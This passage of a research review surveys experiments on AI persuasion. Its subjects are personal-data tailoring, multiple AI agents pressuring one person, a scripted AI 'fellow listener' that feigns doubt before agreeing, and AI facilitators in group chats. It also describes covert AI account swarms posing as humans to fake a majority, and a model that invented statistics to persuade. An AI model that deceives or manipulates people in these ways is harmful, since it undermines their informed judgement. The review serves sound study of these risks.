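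Chance may explain part of the disagreement. The gain in Salvi and colleagues' experiment only narrowly reached significance, and small experiments with significant results tend to overestimate the true effect. Their experiment, which used debates, also differed from most of the others in ways that could have made personal data more useful.

Participants in those debates had to argue for an assigned side, so what they wrote revealed little about their own opinions, and GPT-4 could learn about them only from the personal data. In the *Science* study, by contrast, people discussed their real views, so even models without personal data could respond to them. This may be one reason why personal data added only 0.43 points on average in that study.

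Message length may also affect how much tailoring helps. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left room for perhaps one argument, while a 200-word message can fit several. If the tax message could cover both cost and fairness without boring anyone, it would move both groups by 10 points and the gain from tailoring would disappear. No experiment described here varied length and tailoring together, so this explanation is untested.

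The studies also used different kinds of personal data. Someone's age and employment status are of little use in predicting which argument for a tax they would find convincing, while personality may be more useful. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested messages matched to people's psychological profiles, including their political ideology. In one of the experiments, participants rated messages that matched their ideology as more persuasive and said they would donate somewhat more to politicians who used them. These were ratings and stated intentions, not changes of opinion. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that political advertisements tailored to personality kept an advantage even when a pop-up warned people about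 the targeting.

Timm and colleagues gave a model demographic and personality data, and in their most persuasive condition also let it invent statistics. In that condition, the model moved opinions in the intended direction 51% of the time, compared with 32% for a text written by a person. The study had only 33 participants and the debate combined both techniques, so it is impossible to tell how much the personal data contributed.

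Conversation history might be even more useful, because it contains people's reasons in their own words. The evidence so far comes from advice, where the user wants help and the model has no reason to look for a weak point. It also covers only five days, while people may use an assistant for months or years. A persuader with that much history might do much better than one with a questionnaire, but testing this would require an experiment in which the model tries to change people's minds.

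### What a shared message gives up

On the *Science* estimate, a system that sends everyone the same message can make up for the lack of tailoring by reaching about five extra readers per hundred. If the advantage of tailoring were 70%, as in Tappin and colleagues' study, the system would need 70 extra readers per hundred. Even that is a modest disadvantage for a system that can post to thousands of people at once, but it is a serious one in a family chat, where the audience can't grow.

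When a group's members have a lot in common, a persuader can tailor one message to all of them. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role‑playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with 4,955 people in the United States. GPT-4 wrote messages using the language and beliefs of the reader's own party. These were about 1.2 points more persuasive than its ordinary messages when they argued for a position and 1.3 points less persuasive when they argued against it, but neither difference was significant. Readers identified the party behind a message only 46% of the time, so GPT-4 may simply have imitated the parties poorly.

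In a mixed group, tailoring a message to one member could make it less persuasive overall, because the other members also read it and it may be wrongly tailored for them. Hackenburg and Margetts' averages allow a rough estimate. If one member of a six-person chat responds to the message as correctly tailored (4.83 points) and the other five respond to it as wrongly tailored (3.12), the average effect is 3.4 points, compared with 6.2 for a generic message. These estimates are noisy and come from people who read alone, and the message would fit some members better than the study's wrongly tailored messages fit their readers. The same problem arises when an AI system tailors a reply to one user in a public thread, as has happened on Reddit, but there the persuader may care more about that user than about everyone else who reads it.

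## One person facing several AI agents

A persuader can also keep the audience at one person and add speakers. Three chatbots in the same conversation can divide the arguments among themselves and endorse one another's points, which leaves the listener outnumbered. In Asch's conformity experiments, the second and third opponents added most of the pressure, but those opponents were people in the same room, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

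### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

Song and colleagues tested whether AI agents can exert similar pressure. They recruited just over 90 adults online to discuss whether self-driving cars belong on public roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. Each participant talked with one, three or five agents and knew the agents were AI. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other.

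The researchers scripted the arguments. A lone agent presented all of them, while agents in a group took turns presenting them, so the content did not depend on the number of speakers. GPT-4 only picked out details such as the participant's name and wrote short replies to what people said. A separate host agent ran the discussion.

Participants rated their agreement with statements about each topic from 1 to 6, before and after the conversations. Song and colleagues defined opinion change as

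Δ*O* = *O*<sub>post</sub> − *O*<sub>pre</sub> if the agents supported the statement,

Δ*O* = *O*<sub>pre</sub> − *O*<sub>post</sub> if the agents opposed it.

A positive score means the person moved towards the agents' position. Someone who goes from 2 to 3 scores +1 if the agents were in favour and −1 if they were against.

When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinions by 0.51 on average and one agent moved them by −0.16, a difference equivalent to about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and their effect did not differ significantly from that of one agent.

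Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents provoked reactance, which is resistance to persuasion that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. One participant compared the five agents to a high-school clique. But the researchers did not measure reactance, and people's own accounts, which the researchers sorted into categories, give a different picture:

| Participants who | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents |
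|---|---|---|---|
| said disagreeing agents had changed their opinion at least somewhat | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| found the disagreeing agents' arguments convincing | 32% | 27% | 36% |
| felt pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |

Participants also rated normative influence, or how far they felt they had to agree, on a seven-point scale. The average rating rose from 3.13 with one agent to 3.83 with five on one topic, and from 2.92 to 3.72 on the other. Ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly. Song and colleagues conclude that people may see several AI agents as one system repeating itself, so the agents' agreement adds pressure without making them more credible.

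However, opinions did not always change more when people felt more pressure. On one of the two topics, people felt more pressure from five agents than from one, but there was no sign that the number of agents affected their opinions (*P* = 0.92).

When the agents agreed with the participant, the researchers measured polarisation as the increase in a person's distance from the scale's midpoint of 3.5. Polarisation was 0.25 with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five, and only the difference between three and five was significant. The number of agents had no significant effect on opinion change in the same conversations. This is odd, because the two measures are identical for anyone who starts on the agents' side and stays there. The polarisation result may depend on a few people who switched sides, or on the different statistical tests the researchers used for the two measures.

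### How much weight the experiment can bear

The estimates are imprecise because each condition had about 30 people. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads puts the advantage of three disagreeing agents over one between 4 and 23 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

Song and colleagues also ran many tests, analysing four outcomes in four overlapping ways, once for each topic, once for agreeing agents and once for disagreeing agents. Their test statistics imply *P* values of about 0.03 for opinion change with disagreeing agents and 0.02 for the one topic that showed an effect. A standard correction for four tests would require a value below 0.0125, so neither result would pass. The increase in felt pressure from disagreeing agents would pass, at about 0.006.

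The five-agent group was also younger, averaging 32 years old, compared with 38 and 39 in the other groups. On one topic, people who talked with five agents tended to feel 0.035 points less pressure for each additional year of age. At that rate, the age gap could explain about a third of the extra pressure that five agents seemed to exert on that topic. It is less likely to explain why five agents did not change opinions more than three did, because younger people in the three-agent group tended to change their opinions more.

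The conditions also differed in more than the number of speakers. Agents in a group praised one another's arguments, and the host pointed out when they agreed. One participant felt like an outsider "for a split second" when the host named three agents who shared a view. A lone agent has no other agents to agree with, so the experiment measures the effect of a visibly united group. Separate agents that never refer to one another might have less influence.

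The lone agent was also a weak baseline. Its average effect of −0.16 is within the margin of error of zero, whereas single models in the *Science* study reliably persuaded people. One of the scripted arguments for self-driving cars was merely that you can relax while the car drives. The 2023 version of GPT-4 could do little to improve on such arguments because its instructions limited it to brief responses. Adding two other agents might help much less with a current model that can supply plenty of evidence on its own.

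### Advice from several AI systems

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied whether several AI advisers help people make better predictions. Predictions can be right or wrong, unlike opinions about video games, which gives people more reason to treat agreement as evidence. The advisers had no position to promote, so the experiment measured help with a decision.

The main study had 260 participants in Japan. Each read 50 profiles of real people and made one kind of prediction: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AI systems, and then gave a final answer.

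The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that make a prediction by working through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each was trained on a different random sample of the data and was right on exactly 70% of the profiles. GPT-4o wrote out the reasons for their predictions in sentences. People's first answers were right 64% of the time.

Three advisers helped more than one adviser did on two of the three tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and the median rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

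Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. The table shows how often people who had first disagreed with the majority of advisers switched to its answer:

| Advisers' answers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Two against one | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| All five agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

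A single dissenter among five advisers significantly reduced how often people switched their answers on the reoffending and dating tasks, but the drop on the income task was not significant. When the advisers split three to two, people became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks, and the advice did not make them significantly more accurate on any task.

Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them usually helped. But when a unanimous panel was wrong, people often abandoned correct answers. On the income task, people who had the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers disagreed with them, compared with 60% when one adviser agreed.

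These comparisons are less reliable than those between panel sizes because the researchers did not randomize whether the advisers agreed. The advisers tended to agree on clear-cut profiles, where people may also have been more willing to reconsider. A stronger test would show different people the same profile and vary only how many advisers agree.

People felt little pressure from the AI advisers, and adding more advisers did not significantly increase it. On a scale from 0 to 6, average ratings of how pushy the AI seemed were between 1.1 and 1.6 in every condition. Feeling more pressure was linked to switching more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. In a second study, the researchers gave three advisers faces, names and a conversational style, but this did not significantly affect accuracy or how often people followed them.

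Tsuchiya and Baba argue that informational influence partly explains their participants' responses, contrary to what Song and colleagues found. Some participants wrote that the majority "seemed more correct", and others described counting votes. The findings may conflict because the tasks differed: someone predicting an income wants to be right, while someone discussing video games may mainly be explaining their values.

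### Why copies are not independent evidence

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had good reason to give some weight to agreement among their advisers, because the advisers had learned from different samples and made different mistakes. This reason doesn't apply when the advisers are copies of one model.

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and each adviser is right 70% of the time. If three advisers make unrelated mistakes and all choose the same answer, the odds that it is right are (0.7/0.3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If the three are copies that always give the same answer, their agreement is guaranteed, so the probability is still 70%.

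Real copies fall between these extremes, because language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. For numerical estimates, statisticians express the overlap as a correlation *ρ* between the advisers' errors. The average of *n* equally accurate estimates is then worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With an illustrative correlation of 0.8, five agents are worth 1.19 independent sources and a hundred are worth 1.25. Adding agents can never take the total above 1/*ρ*. Repeated agreement among copies shows that a model answers consistently, but the model may be consistently wrong.

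A second copy can still be useful if it supplies a new argument that the listener can check, though a single agent could have presented that argument just as well. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the extra agents had no arguments to add, and they had not reached their positions separately because the researchers had assigned them all the same side. When an operator tells every agent what to argue, their agreement is evidence only of what the operator wants.

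Using different models helps if their errors differ, but agents that talk to one another can lose that advantage. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Science Advances* in which agents reached a consensus by adopting the popular opinion without outside prompting. Two later preprints suggest the same tendency can lead models to accept incorrect answers. Ten agents that agree after a discussion may therefore be repeating the view most common among them at the start.

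The result of such a discussion can also depend on features of the group unrelated to the truth. Quadir, of City St George's, University of London, reports on research showing that groups built from the same model and given the same task can reach opposite outcomes just because one group is larger. In simulations summarised by NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, agents that began on the same side of a polarising topic drifted away from it, often towards liberal positions. This bias had not shown up when each model was tested alone. Someone who sees only the final agreement can't tell whether it came from evidence or from a shared tendency.

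### Political talk with AI coworkers

People may also go along with a group of agents without believing them. In two experiments published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* in June 2026, Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University studied what people say about politics in small group chats. Dolan (2026) explains in *People shift their political opinions to match the room* that someone who stays silent in a chat with colleagues may attract attention, while a user of a large public platform can scroll past a controversial topic unnoticed.

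According to Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026), 360 American participants imagined that they had just started a new job and that three coworkers had invited them to an informal chat. They knew the coworkers were AI agents. The agents consistently took either liberal or conservative positions on gun ownership, immigration, abortion, compulsory childhood vaccination and teaching about gender in primary schools. On each topic, one coworker gave an opinion and asked for the participant's, and the conversation lasted five turns.

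Another model, GPT-5.2, then read each conversation and rated the participant's stated position from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The average was +0.21 in conservative chats and −0.56 in liberal ones. In the second experiment, participants reported their own ideology before the chat. After adjusting for it, the averages were still +0.12 and −0.38. Participants' own ideology explained 22% of the variation in their stated positions, and the political leaning of the chat explained 4%. For two groups of equal size, 4% corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is a modest but noticeable effect.

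The ratings describe what people wrote in front of the agents. A private questionnaire before the chat can show that a participant started out conservative, but only a second one afterwards could show whether they had become less so. The results are therefore evidence that people conformed in what they said, but do not establish that they were persuaded.

Participants could have adjusted what they said without changing their minds. Someone who supports legal abortion with a time limit might stress the right to choose among liberals and the limit among conservatives, and mean both. Participants may also have been playing the part of a new employee who wants to get on with everyone. The ratings are uncertain too, because a model that reads the whole conversation might rate the participant's messages differently depending on what the coworkers wrote.

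What people say can still affect what they believe later. Deutsch and Gerard's participants held to their judgements more firmly after writing them down, and someone who has defended a position to colleagues may find it harder to drop. An experiment could test this by privately asking people for their opinions a month after the chat. It would also need to compare three AI coworkers with one to learn whether the number of agents matters.

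### Swarms of AI accounts

In all three sets of experiments, participants knew that the agents were AI. On social media, one operator can run many covert agents, which are AI accounts that pass as human. Readers who take the accounts for separate people have good reason to treat their agreement as evidence, even though one operator may have written all the instructions. Tsuchiya and Baba call such a group an "artificial majority" and note that it is much easier to create with AI than with human advisers.

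Researchers warned in *Science* in 2026 about coordinated swarms of AI accounts. Some of the abilities such a swarm would need already exist. Mitsui and Kawamura's agents, for example, kept to a political line while responding to what each person wrote. But the claim that swarms will change public opinion on a large scale is a forecast. None of the experiments described here placed people among covert agents and measured their private beliefs afterwards.

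The evidence on group size does not suggest that a larger swarm would be more persuasive in a single conversation. If three agents work as well as five, an operator with 3,000 accounts would do better to put three in each of a thousand discussions than to concentrate them in a few. Spreading them out might also make the coordination harder to notice. This reasoning assumes that Song and colleagues' result holds for people who don't know they are dealing with AI, which nobody has shown. Reactance might set in later if people take the agents for ordinary people who disagree with them.

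A swarm might also distort public debate without persuading anyone. If agents lead some people to soften what they say, as the coworker experiments suggest they can, other readers will see those softened statements and may take them for real opinions. The apparent majority would then include people as well as agents. This too is a prediction, and it depends on whether people adjust their stated views for strangers online as they did for imagined colleagues.

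Song and colleagues recommend that platforms limit the number of bots each organisation can run and look for accounts that work together to spread a message. Moderators who check posts one at a time could miss a swarm, because each post may be accurate and unremarkable on its own.

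## A fellow listener who agrees or holds out

An operator with several AI agents can have one of them play a fellow listener instead of arguing. This agent hears the same case as the person and visibly accepts or resists it. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, an experiment by Rikuo Sasaki and Michimasa Inaba of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, tested whether such a listener affects how far people are persuaded.

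The researchers recruited 480 adults through CrowdWorks, a Japanese website for paid online tasks, and assigned 120 to each of four conditions. In every condition, a persuader built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 argued for eating regular meals, balanced meals or both, depending on which habits the participant had rated poorly. One group talked with the persuader alone. In the other three groups, a second GPT-4.1 agent, called Yuu, took part as a fellow listener:

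- Yuu had a friendly chat with the participant beforehand and later came round to the persuader's view.
- Yuu came round, but there was no chat beforehand.
- Yuu had the friendly chat but never came round.

The chat lasted five turns and covered exercise, sleep or cleaning. Yuu was instructed to show empathy, ask questions and talk about itself, and in one chat it claimed to let things pile up on its desk. The persuader joined after this chat. Yuu's messages appeared on the participant's side of the screen, next to a pink robot icon that matched the participant's pink human one. Participants could see that Yuu was an AI agent but was in the same position as they were.

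### Five turns of persuasion

In each turn, the persuader wrote up to five sentences and Yuu replied in up to three. The participant answered last, after seeing Yuu's reaction.

Yuu raised doubts in the first two turns. In two conditions, the program then switched Yuu's instructions at turn three, and Yuu began to agree. In one conversation, Yuu asked whether a convenience-store salad would do any good. The persuader said it was a perfectly good first step, and Yuu replied that this put it at ease and that it might try for three days. When Yuu held out, it kept finding obstacles instead, such as extra washing-up and frozen vegetables that taste a bit off. One parent agreed with these objections and added more, including having a child who leaves the whole bowl of miso soup if it has vegetables in it.

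After the conversation, participants reread the messages and rated how far they had accepted the persuasion when they wrote each of their own. In both conditions where Yuu came to agree, average acceptance jumped between turns two and three (*P* < 0.0001). It rose more gradually when there was no companion, and did not rise significantly between those turns when Yuu held out.

Part of the jump seems to be a recovery. While Yuu was still sceptical, participants in these conditions reported notably less acceptance than people who talked with the persuader alone, so Yuu's later agreement may have undone the effect of its own doubts.

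The ratings may also exaggerate the jump. Participants could see Yuu's change of heart when they gave their ratings, and they rated Yuu's acceptance in the same questionnaire. Before the experiment, they had practised judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

### Attitudes after the conversation

The main outcome was how much participants' answers to questions about how they eat changed on a five-point scale. They answered in a questionnaire rather than in front of Yuu, so the change measures persuasion more than public conformity. Among people who had chatted with Yuu beforehand, attitudes changed 0.625 points more when Yuu came to agree than when it held out, or about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People with no companion changed 0.358 points more than people whose companion held out.

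Subtracting the reported differences from one another shows how each kind of companion compares with having none:

| Companion | Attitude change compared with no companion | Equivalent on a 0 to 100 scale | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came round, after a friendly chat | +0.267 | +7 | No |
| Came round, no chat | −0.158 | −4 | No |
| Held out, after a friendly chat | −0.358 | −9 | Yes |

An agreeing companion did not significantly increase persuasion compared with no companion, and without the friendly chat, persuasion was slightly lower with the companion than without. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, since the smallest difference in attitude change that reached significance was 0.358. The evidence is stronger that a sceptical companion reduces persuasion. This fits with Asch's finding that one dissenting partner greatly weakens a majority's influence, although here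 the dissenter was a machine and faced only one persuader.

The friendly chat seems to have increased persuasion when Yuu came to agree. Attitudes changed 0.425 points more with the chat than without it, perhaps because people cared more about the opinion of an agent they had got to know. But Sasaki and Inaba did not test a version in which Yuu held out without the chat, so it is unclear whether a stranger's doubts would have reduced persuasion as much.

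It is also hard to separate the effect of Yuu's agreeing or holding out from the effect of what Yuu said. A hold-out raises objections that the participant may not have thought of, and the persuader has to use part of each short message to answer them. Yuu's instructions for raising doubts even said that the discussion should help the persuader "to persuade more effectively". An experiment could isolate the reaction by having the companion say only whether it was convinced.

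The attitude questions also changed slightly. Before the conversation, people said how often they ate three meals a day or whether they considered nutritional balance. Afterwards, they said how often they would like to eat three meals or whether they would like to consider balance in future. Most people would like to eat better than they do, so some of the measured change would probably have appeared without any persuasion. Comparisons between the four groups are more trustworthy than the size of any one group's change, because all four answered the same questions.

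All the measures were self-reported, and nobody checked what participants ate in the following weeks. The experiment also covered only one topic, on which few people disagree in principle, so Yuu's doubts were mostly about convenience. A companion might have less influence in an argument about abortion, where people have firmer views, or it might have more influence if it raised a moral objection that the participant shared. All the participants were Japanese crowdworkers, and people elsewhere may respond differently to a companion's doubts.

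### When another listener's reaction is informative

Listeners have good reason to pay attention to each other's reactions, because an argument that convinces someone who had disagreed with it is more likely to be a good one. Mercier and Strickland (2012), in *Evaluating Arguments From the Reaction of the Audience*, tested whether people reason this way. They described conversations to Americans recruited online without revealing the arguments, so the experiments measured judgements about arguments rather than persuasion.

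When John's argument convinced Michael, who had disagreed with him, 96% of participants thought the argument was likely to be good. Only 36% thought so when Michael had agreed with John from the start, and most of the rest said they couldn't tell. When Michael disagreed and paid no attention, but a third man overheard the argument and found it convincing, 72% thought it was likely to be good.

This suggests that Yuu's doubts in the first two turns may have made its later agreement more convincing. Agreement from the start would have been little evidence of the quality of the persuader's case. Yuu's later agreement was no evidence of it either, because the program made Yuu agree at turn three whatever the persuader had written.

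In another experiment, Mercier and Strickland described an argument that convinced the person it was aimed at but not an onlooker, who thought of counterarguments. When nobody had special expertise, most participants said they couldn't tell whether the argument was good. When a physicist had convinced a layman but not another physicist, 53% thought the argument was likely to be poor. When a physicist had convinced another physicist but not a layman, 53% thought it was likely to be good. By this logic, in a conversation about diet, a doctor's doubts should hurt a persuader more than Yuu's would.

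### Applause

Listeners don't always reason so carefully about what a reaction means. The psychologist Shelly Chaiken argued that people often save effort by relying on simple cues instead of assessing the arguments. In an experiment reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message* (Chaiken, 1980), students read a message with two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable communicator. Students who expected to discuss the topic afterwards changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference to them. Likability mattered more for students who did not expect a discussion. In a later account of the theory, Chaiken lists the audience's reaction among the simple cues people rely on.

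Axsom, Yates and Chaiken tested in 1987 whether an audience's applause makes a speech more persuasive. Participants heard a recorded speech with either strong or weak arguments, and the recorded audience responded with or without enthusiasm. The researchers also varied how much reason participants had to listen carefully. Participants with little reason to do so were more likely to agree with the speaker when the applause was enthusiastic, while the others responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. The participants never met the audience, so a wish to fit in is unlikely to explain the effect.

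Research on other audiences broadly supports the idea that people use such cues, but much of it concerns what people think of the speaker. In *Audience Reaction and Its Effect On Perceived Expertise* (1975), two groups watched the same televised lecture on an unfamiliar technical topic, one with shots of positive audience reactions and the other with shots of negative ones. People who saw the negative reactions rated the lecturer as less expert, more confusing and shallower. Since no group saw the lecture without reactions, the study can't show whether approval helped the lecturer or disapproval hurt him. Sasaki and Inaba did include a baseline of this kind, a group with no companion.

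*Candidate Performance and Observable Audience Response*, a study of the first Clinton–Trump debate in 2016, notes that an audience's reaction can change people's view of a speaker more than the remark that prompted it. But it adds that researchers have not yet studied in depth how the effects of applause, laughter and booing differ.

If the 1987 result also applies to AI companions, Yuu's agreement should matter most to people who have little interest in the topic. Someone who has just received a worrying diagnosis might disregard Yuu's agreement and examine the persuader's advice. Sasaki and Inaba did not vary how much participants cared about their diet, so they could not test this.

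### Hecklers

A heckler resembles the hold-out more than an unenthusiastic audience does, because a heckler objects during the speech and the speaker can respond. In 1976, Petty and Brock had people listen to a speech with or without heckling, and varied whether and how the speaker replied. Heckling reduced agreement with the speaker, but a calm reply that addressed the heckler's point restored most of it.

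Sasaki and Inaba's results raise doubts about how much a good reply can help. Their persuader had instructions to answer every objection and did so politely, with concrete suggestions, yet the hold-out still reduced attitude change. One likely difference from heckling is that Yuu responded to each answer with a new objection, so participants could see that the replies had failed to satisfy the only other listener. People who hear a speaker answer a heckler may never find out whether the heckler was satisfied.

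The speaker's reply may still matter in a group chat with an AI system, which can answer an objection quickly and in detail. If the objector then concedes, the exchange may even make the AI more persuasive to the rest of the group, because they have watched a critic change their mind.

### Overheard messages

People can also become witnesses themselves when they overhear a message that seems meant for someone else. In a 1962 study by Walster and Festinger, as described in a psychology textbook published by Macmillan, participants heard a recording that they believed was two graduate students talking in another room. Participants who thought the students were unaware of them changed their attitudes more than those who thought the students knew someone was listening, presumably because the first group had no reason to suspect the students of choosing their words to influence them.

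Later work has given mixed support. Brock and Becker (1965), in *Ineffectiveness of "overheard" counterpropaganda*, reported that the approach was ineffective. According to Saito (2015), in *"Overheard" Persuasive Communication Using Agents*, Walster and Festinger had found that the advantage of overheard messages depended on whether the topic was relevant to the listener.

Researchers in Japan have since tried overheard messages with animated agents. In Suzuki and Yamada's *Persuasion through overheard communication by life-like agents* (2004), visitors to a shopping website watched two agents talk. A 2005 paper by the same researchers, as summarised by Saito, found that people were more interested in buying a product when one agent recommended it to another than when the agent recommended it to them directly. *Effective Engagement by Agents for Sense of Ownership and Self-Determination*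 (2026), an online survey of 400 people, examined how to encourage people to take part in social causes, focusing on whether they felt personally responsible and free to choose. Its results also favoured overheard conversations between agents when the message addressed an individual rather than a group.

Walster and Festinger's explanation doesn't work well for these agents, because a shopper who watches two characters discuss a product on a shop's website almost certainly knows that the shop meant them to hear the conversation. Perhaps people feel less pressure when a persuader is talking to someone else, and so have less reason to resist.

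In Suzuki and Yamada's 2005 experiment, the agent that received the recommendation did little more than make sounds of acknowledgement. Saito varied how the listening agent reacted. She had 45 university students watch one agent try to persuade another about four topics, including wearing seat belts in the back of a car and the dangers of late-night snacks. Five times per topic, the student chose a positive or negative response on the screen, and then the listening agent responded. For some students it always agreed with the persuader, for others it always objected, and for the rest it copied whatever the student had just chosen. In all three conditions it made a positive comment at the end.

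Students' opinions moved toward the persuader's position in all three conditions. They moved more when the second agent copied the student than when it always objected, but the overall difference between conditions was not statistically significant (*P* < 0.10), so this is weak evidence. Students who watched the objecting agent also chose positive responses less often during the conversation. As in Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, constant agreement had no clear advantage. Some students said they felt both agents were trying to persuade them.

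The copying agent also made the persuader seem more trustworthy, even though the persuader behaved the same way in all three conditions. Saito suggests that people come to like an agent that shares their opinion. A companion that voices a listener's doubts before agreeing may therefore be more useful to a persuader than one that agrees with the persuader throughout, and the listener would find it difficult to tell such a companion from an honest sceptic.

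## Messages to the whole group or to each member in private

In the AI experiments described so far, each conversation had one human listener. When several people discuss something, an AI system can post in their shared chat or write to each of them separately.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, compared messages sent to the whole group with messages sent to each member in private. Their model helped groups share information and reach a decision but did not argue for an answer, so the experiment measured help with a decision rather than persuasion. The experiment is relevant here because the researchers randomised the channel.

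### A decision that needs everyone's information

The groups worked on a hidden profile, a task in which the members together have enough information to find the best option but no member has enough alone. Each group of three had to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. The candidates were rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, and the best candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most attributes. All three members saw the ratings for four attributes, and each also saw the ratings for two that the others did not see.

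| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The group, if it shares everything | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favourite, so a vote before any discussion would be a tie. Member 2 has seen only one of A's exceptional ratings and will rank A above B only if the other members mention the remaining three. Groups often fail at such tasks because they spend their time discussing information that everyone already has.

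The study recruited 414 participants through Prolific and put them in 138 groups of three. Of these groups, 46 had no model, 46 had a model that messaged each member privately, and 46 had a model that messaged the whole group. Members chatted with one another by text for at least five minutes and then voted individually. Each earned a $1.50 bonus if all three chose A.

Whenever someone posted in the group chat, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for helpfulness. It could summarise the ratings mentioned so far, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by arguing for a rival to whichever candidate was ahead. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that message in fewer than 75 words. It had access only to the candidate ratings that members had mentioned in the chat, and it was not told who the best candidate was.

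### The same success rate in both channels

Without the model, 15 of the 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose A, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) both when the model messaged the whole group and when it messaged each member in private. The odds of a group unanimously choosing A were 2.69 times as high with the model in either channel as without it (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28).

The experiment was too small to rule out a large difference between the channels, even though their counts were identical. With 46 groups per channel, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −20 to +20 percentage points, and a 20-point difference would be nearly as large as the 24-point gain from having a model at all. Researchers would need more than 350 groups per channel to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

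Part of the gain may also have come from helping groups agree rather than helping them identify A. A group failed if one member disagreed, and the odds of a unanimous vote, whether for A or another candidate, were more than four times as high with a model. Only unanimous groups could get the bonus, so members who still had doubts had a reason to vote with the others.

The two channels seem to have changed the discussions in somewhat different ways. In this table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from groups without a model:

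| Measure | Private messages | Shared messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of A disclosed that only one member had seen (1.7 without a model) | 1.9 | 2.3* |
| Repetition of information everyone had | −52%* | −38% |
| Messages agreeing on a candidate | +57%* | +59%* |
| Messages about how to reach a decision | +19% | +54%* |
| Vague messages about a candidate | −13% | −35%* |

None of the direct comparisons between private and shared messages was significant, so these differences are only suggestive.

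Private messages may have helped people act on what they had learned, even though less information came out. In an exploratory analysis, Córdova and colleagues worked out whether the information each member had seen by the end clearly favoured A. Among groups where it did so for at least two members, 11 of the 13 with private messages chose A, compared with 16 of the 23 with shared messages and 9 of the 18 without a model. The researchers suggest that a private facilitator can repeat points that people tend to discount because they conflict with their first preference. A persuader in the same position could repeat only the points that suit its case, without the other members knowing.

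The two conditions also differed in more than the channel. Only 22% of people in the private condition received a nudge, compared with 59% in the shared condition, where everyone in a group saw every nudge. Devil's-advocate messages reached 56% and 76%, respectively. The shared model's instructions listed which attributes each member had information about, while each private model's instructions listed this only for its own user, so the shared model was better placed to ask the right person for a missing rating.

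### Which channel people preferred

Participants rated the shared facilitator higher on all eight questions about its usefulness, and seven of the differences were significant. The largest difference, 0.56 points on a five-point scale, was in how far people felt they were collaborating with it. One participant in the private condition disliked that the model "had different responses for every group member". Some of the gap may be because people with a private facilitator could not see it encourage the others to share information, which was one of the things they had to rate. People in the two conditions did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the task or how well they thought the discussion went.

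An earlier study, *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2022), compared ways for a chatbot to ask quiet members to contribute. According to Córdova and colleagues, private requests were more effective than public ones, but participants thought private messages made the chatbot less transparent. Participants also said it was less embarrassing when the chatbot asked another member to pass the request on.

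An AI system can also relay a private message to the shared chat. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 24 groups of three "senior" members and one "junior" member. In one condition, the junior member could send objections privately to an AI system, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Junior members participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied, so hiding who had raised an objection was evidently not enough to make them comfortable raising it. When the system posted only counterarguments it had generated itself, the atmosphere and satisfaction improved.

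### When more information does not change the decision

An earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025), found that a shared facilitator got people to share more information but did not improve their decisions. In it, 281 groups of five chose which of three fictional cities would host a sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, and others had a one-time reminder to share information, a human facilitator or GPT-4o. GPT-4o posted in the group chat every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

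Groups with the model mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with the model, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. But 23% of groups with the model chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator and 30% of groups with a human one. The differences in choosing the best city are within the margin of error.

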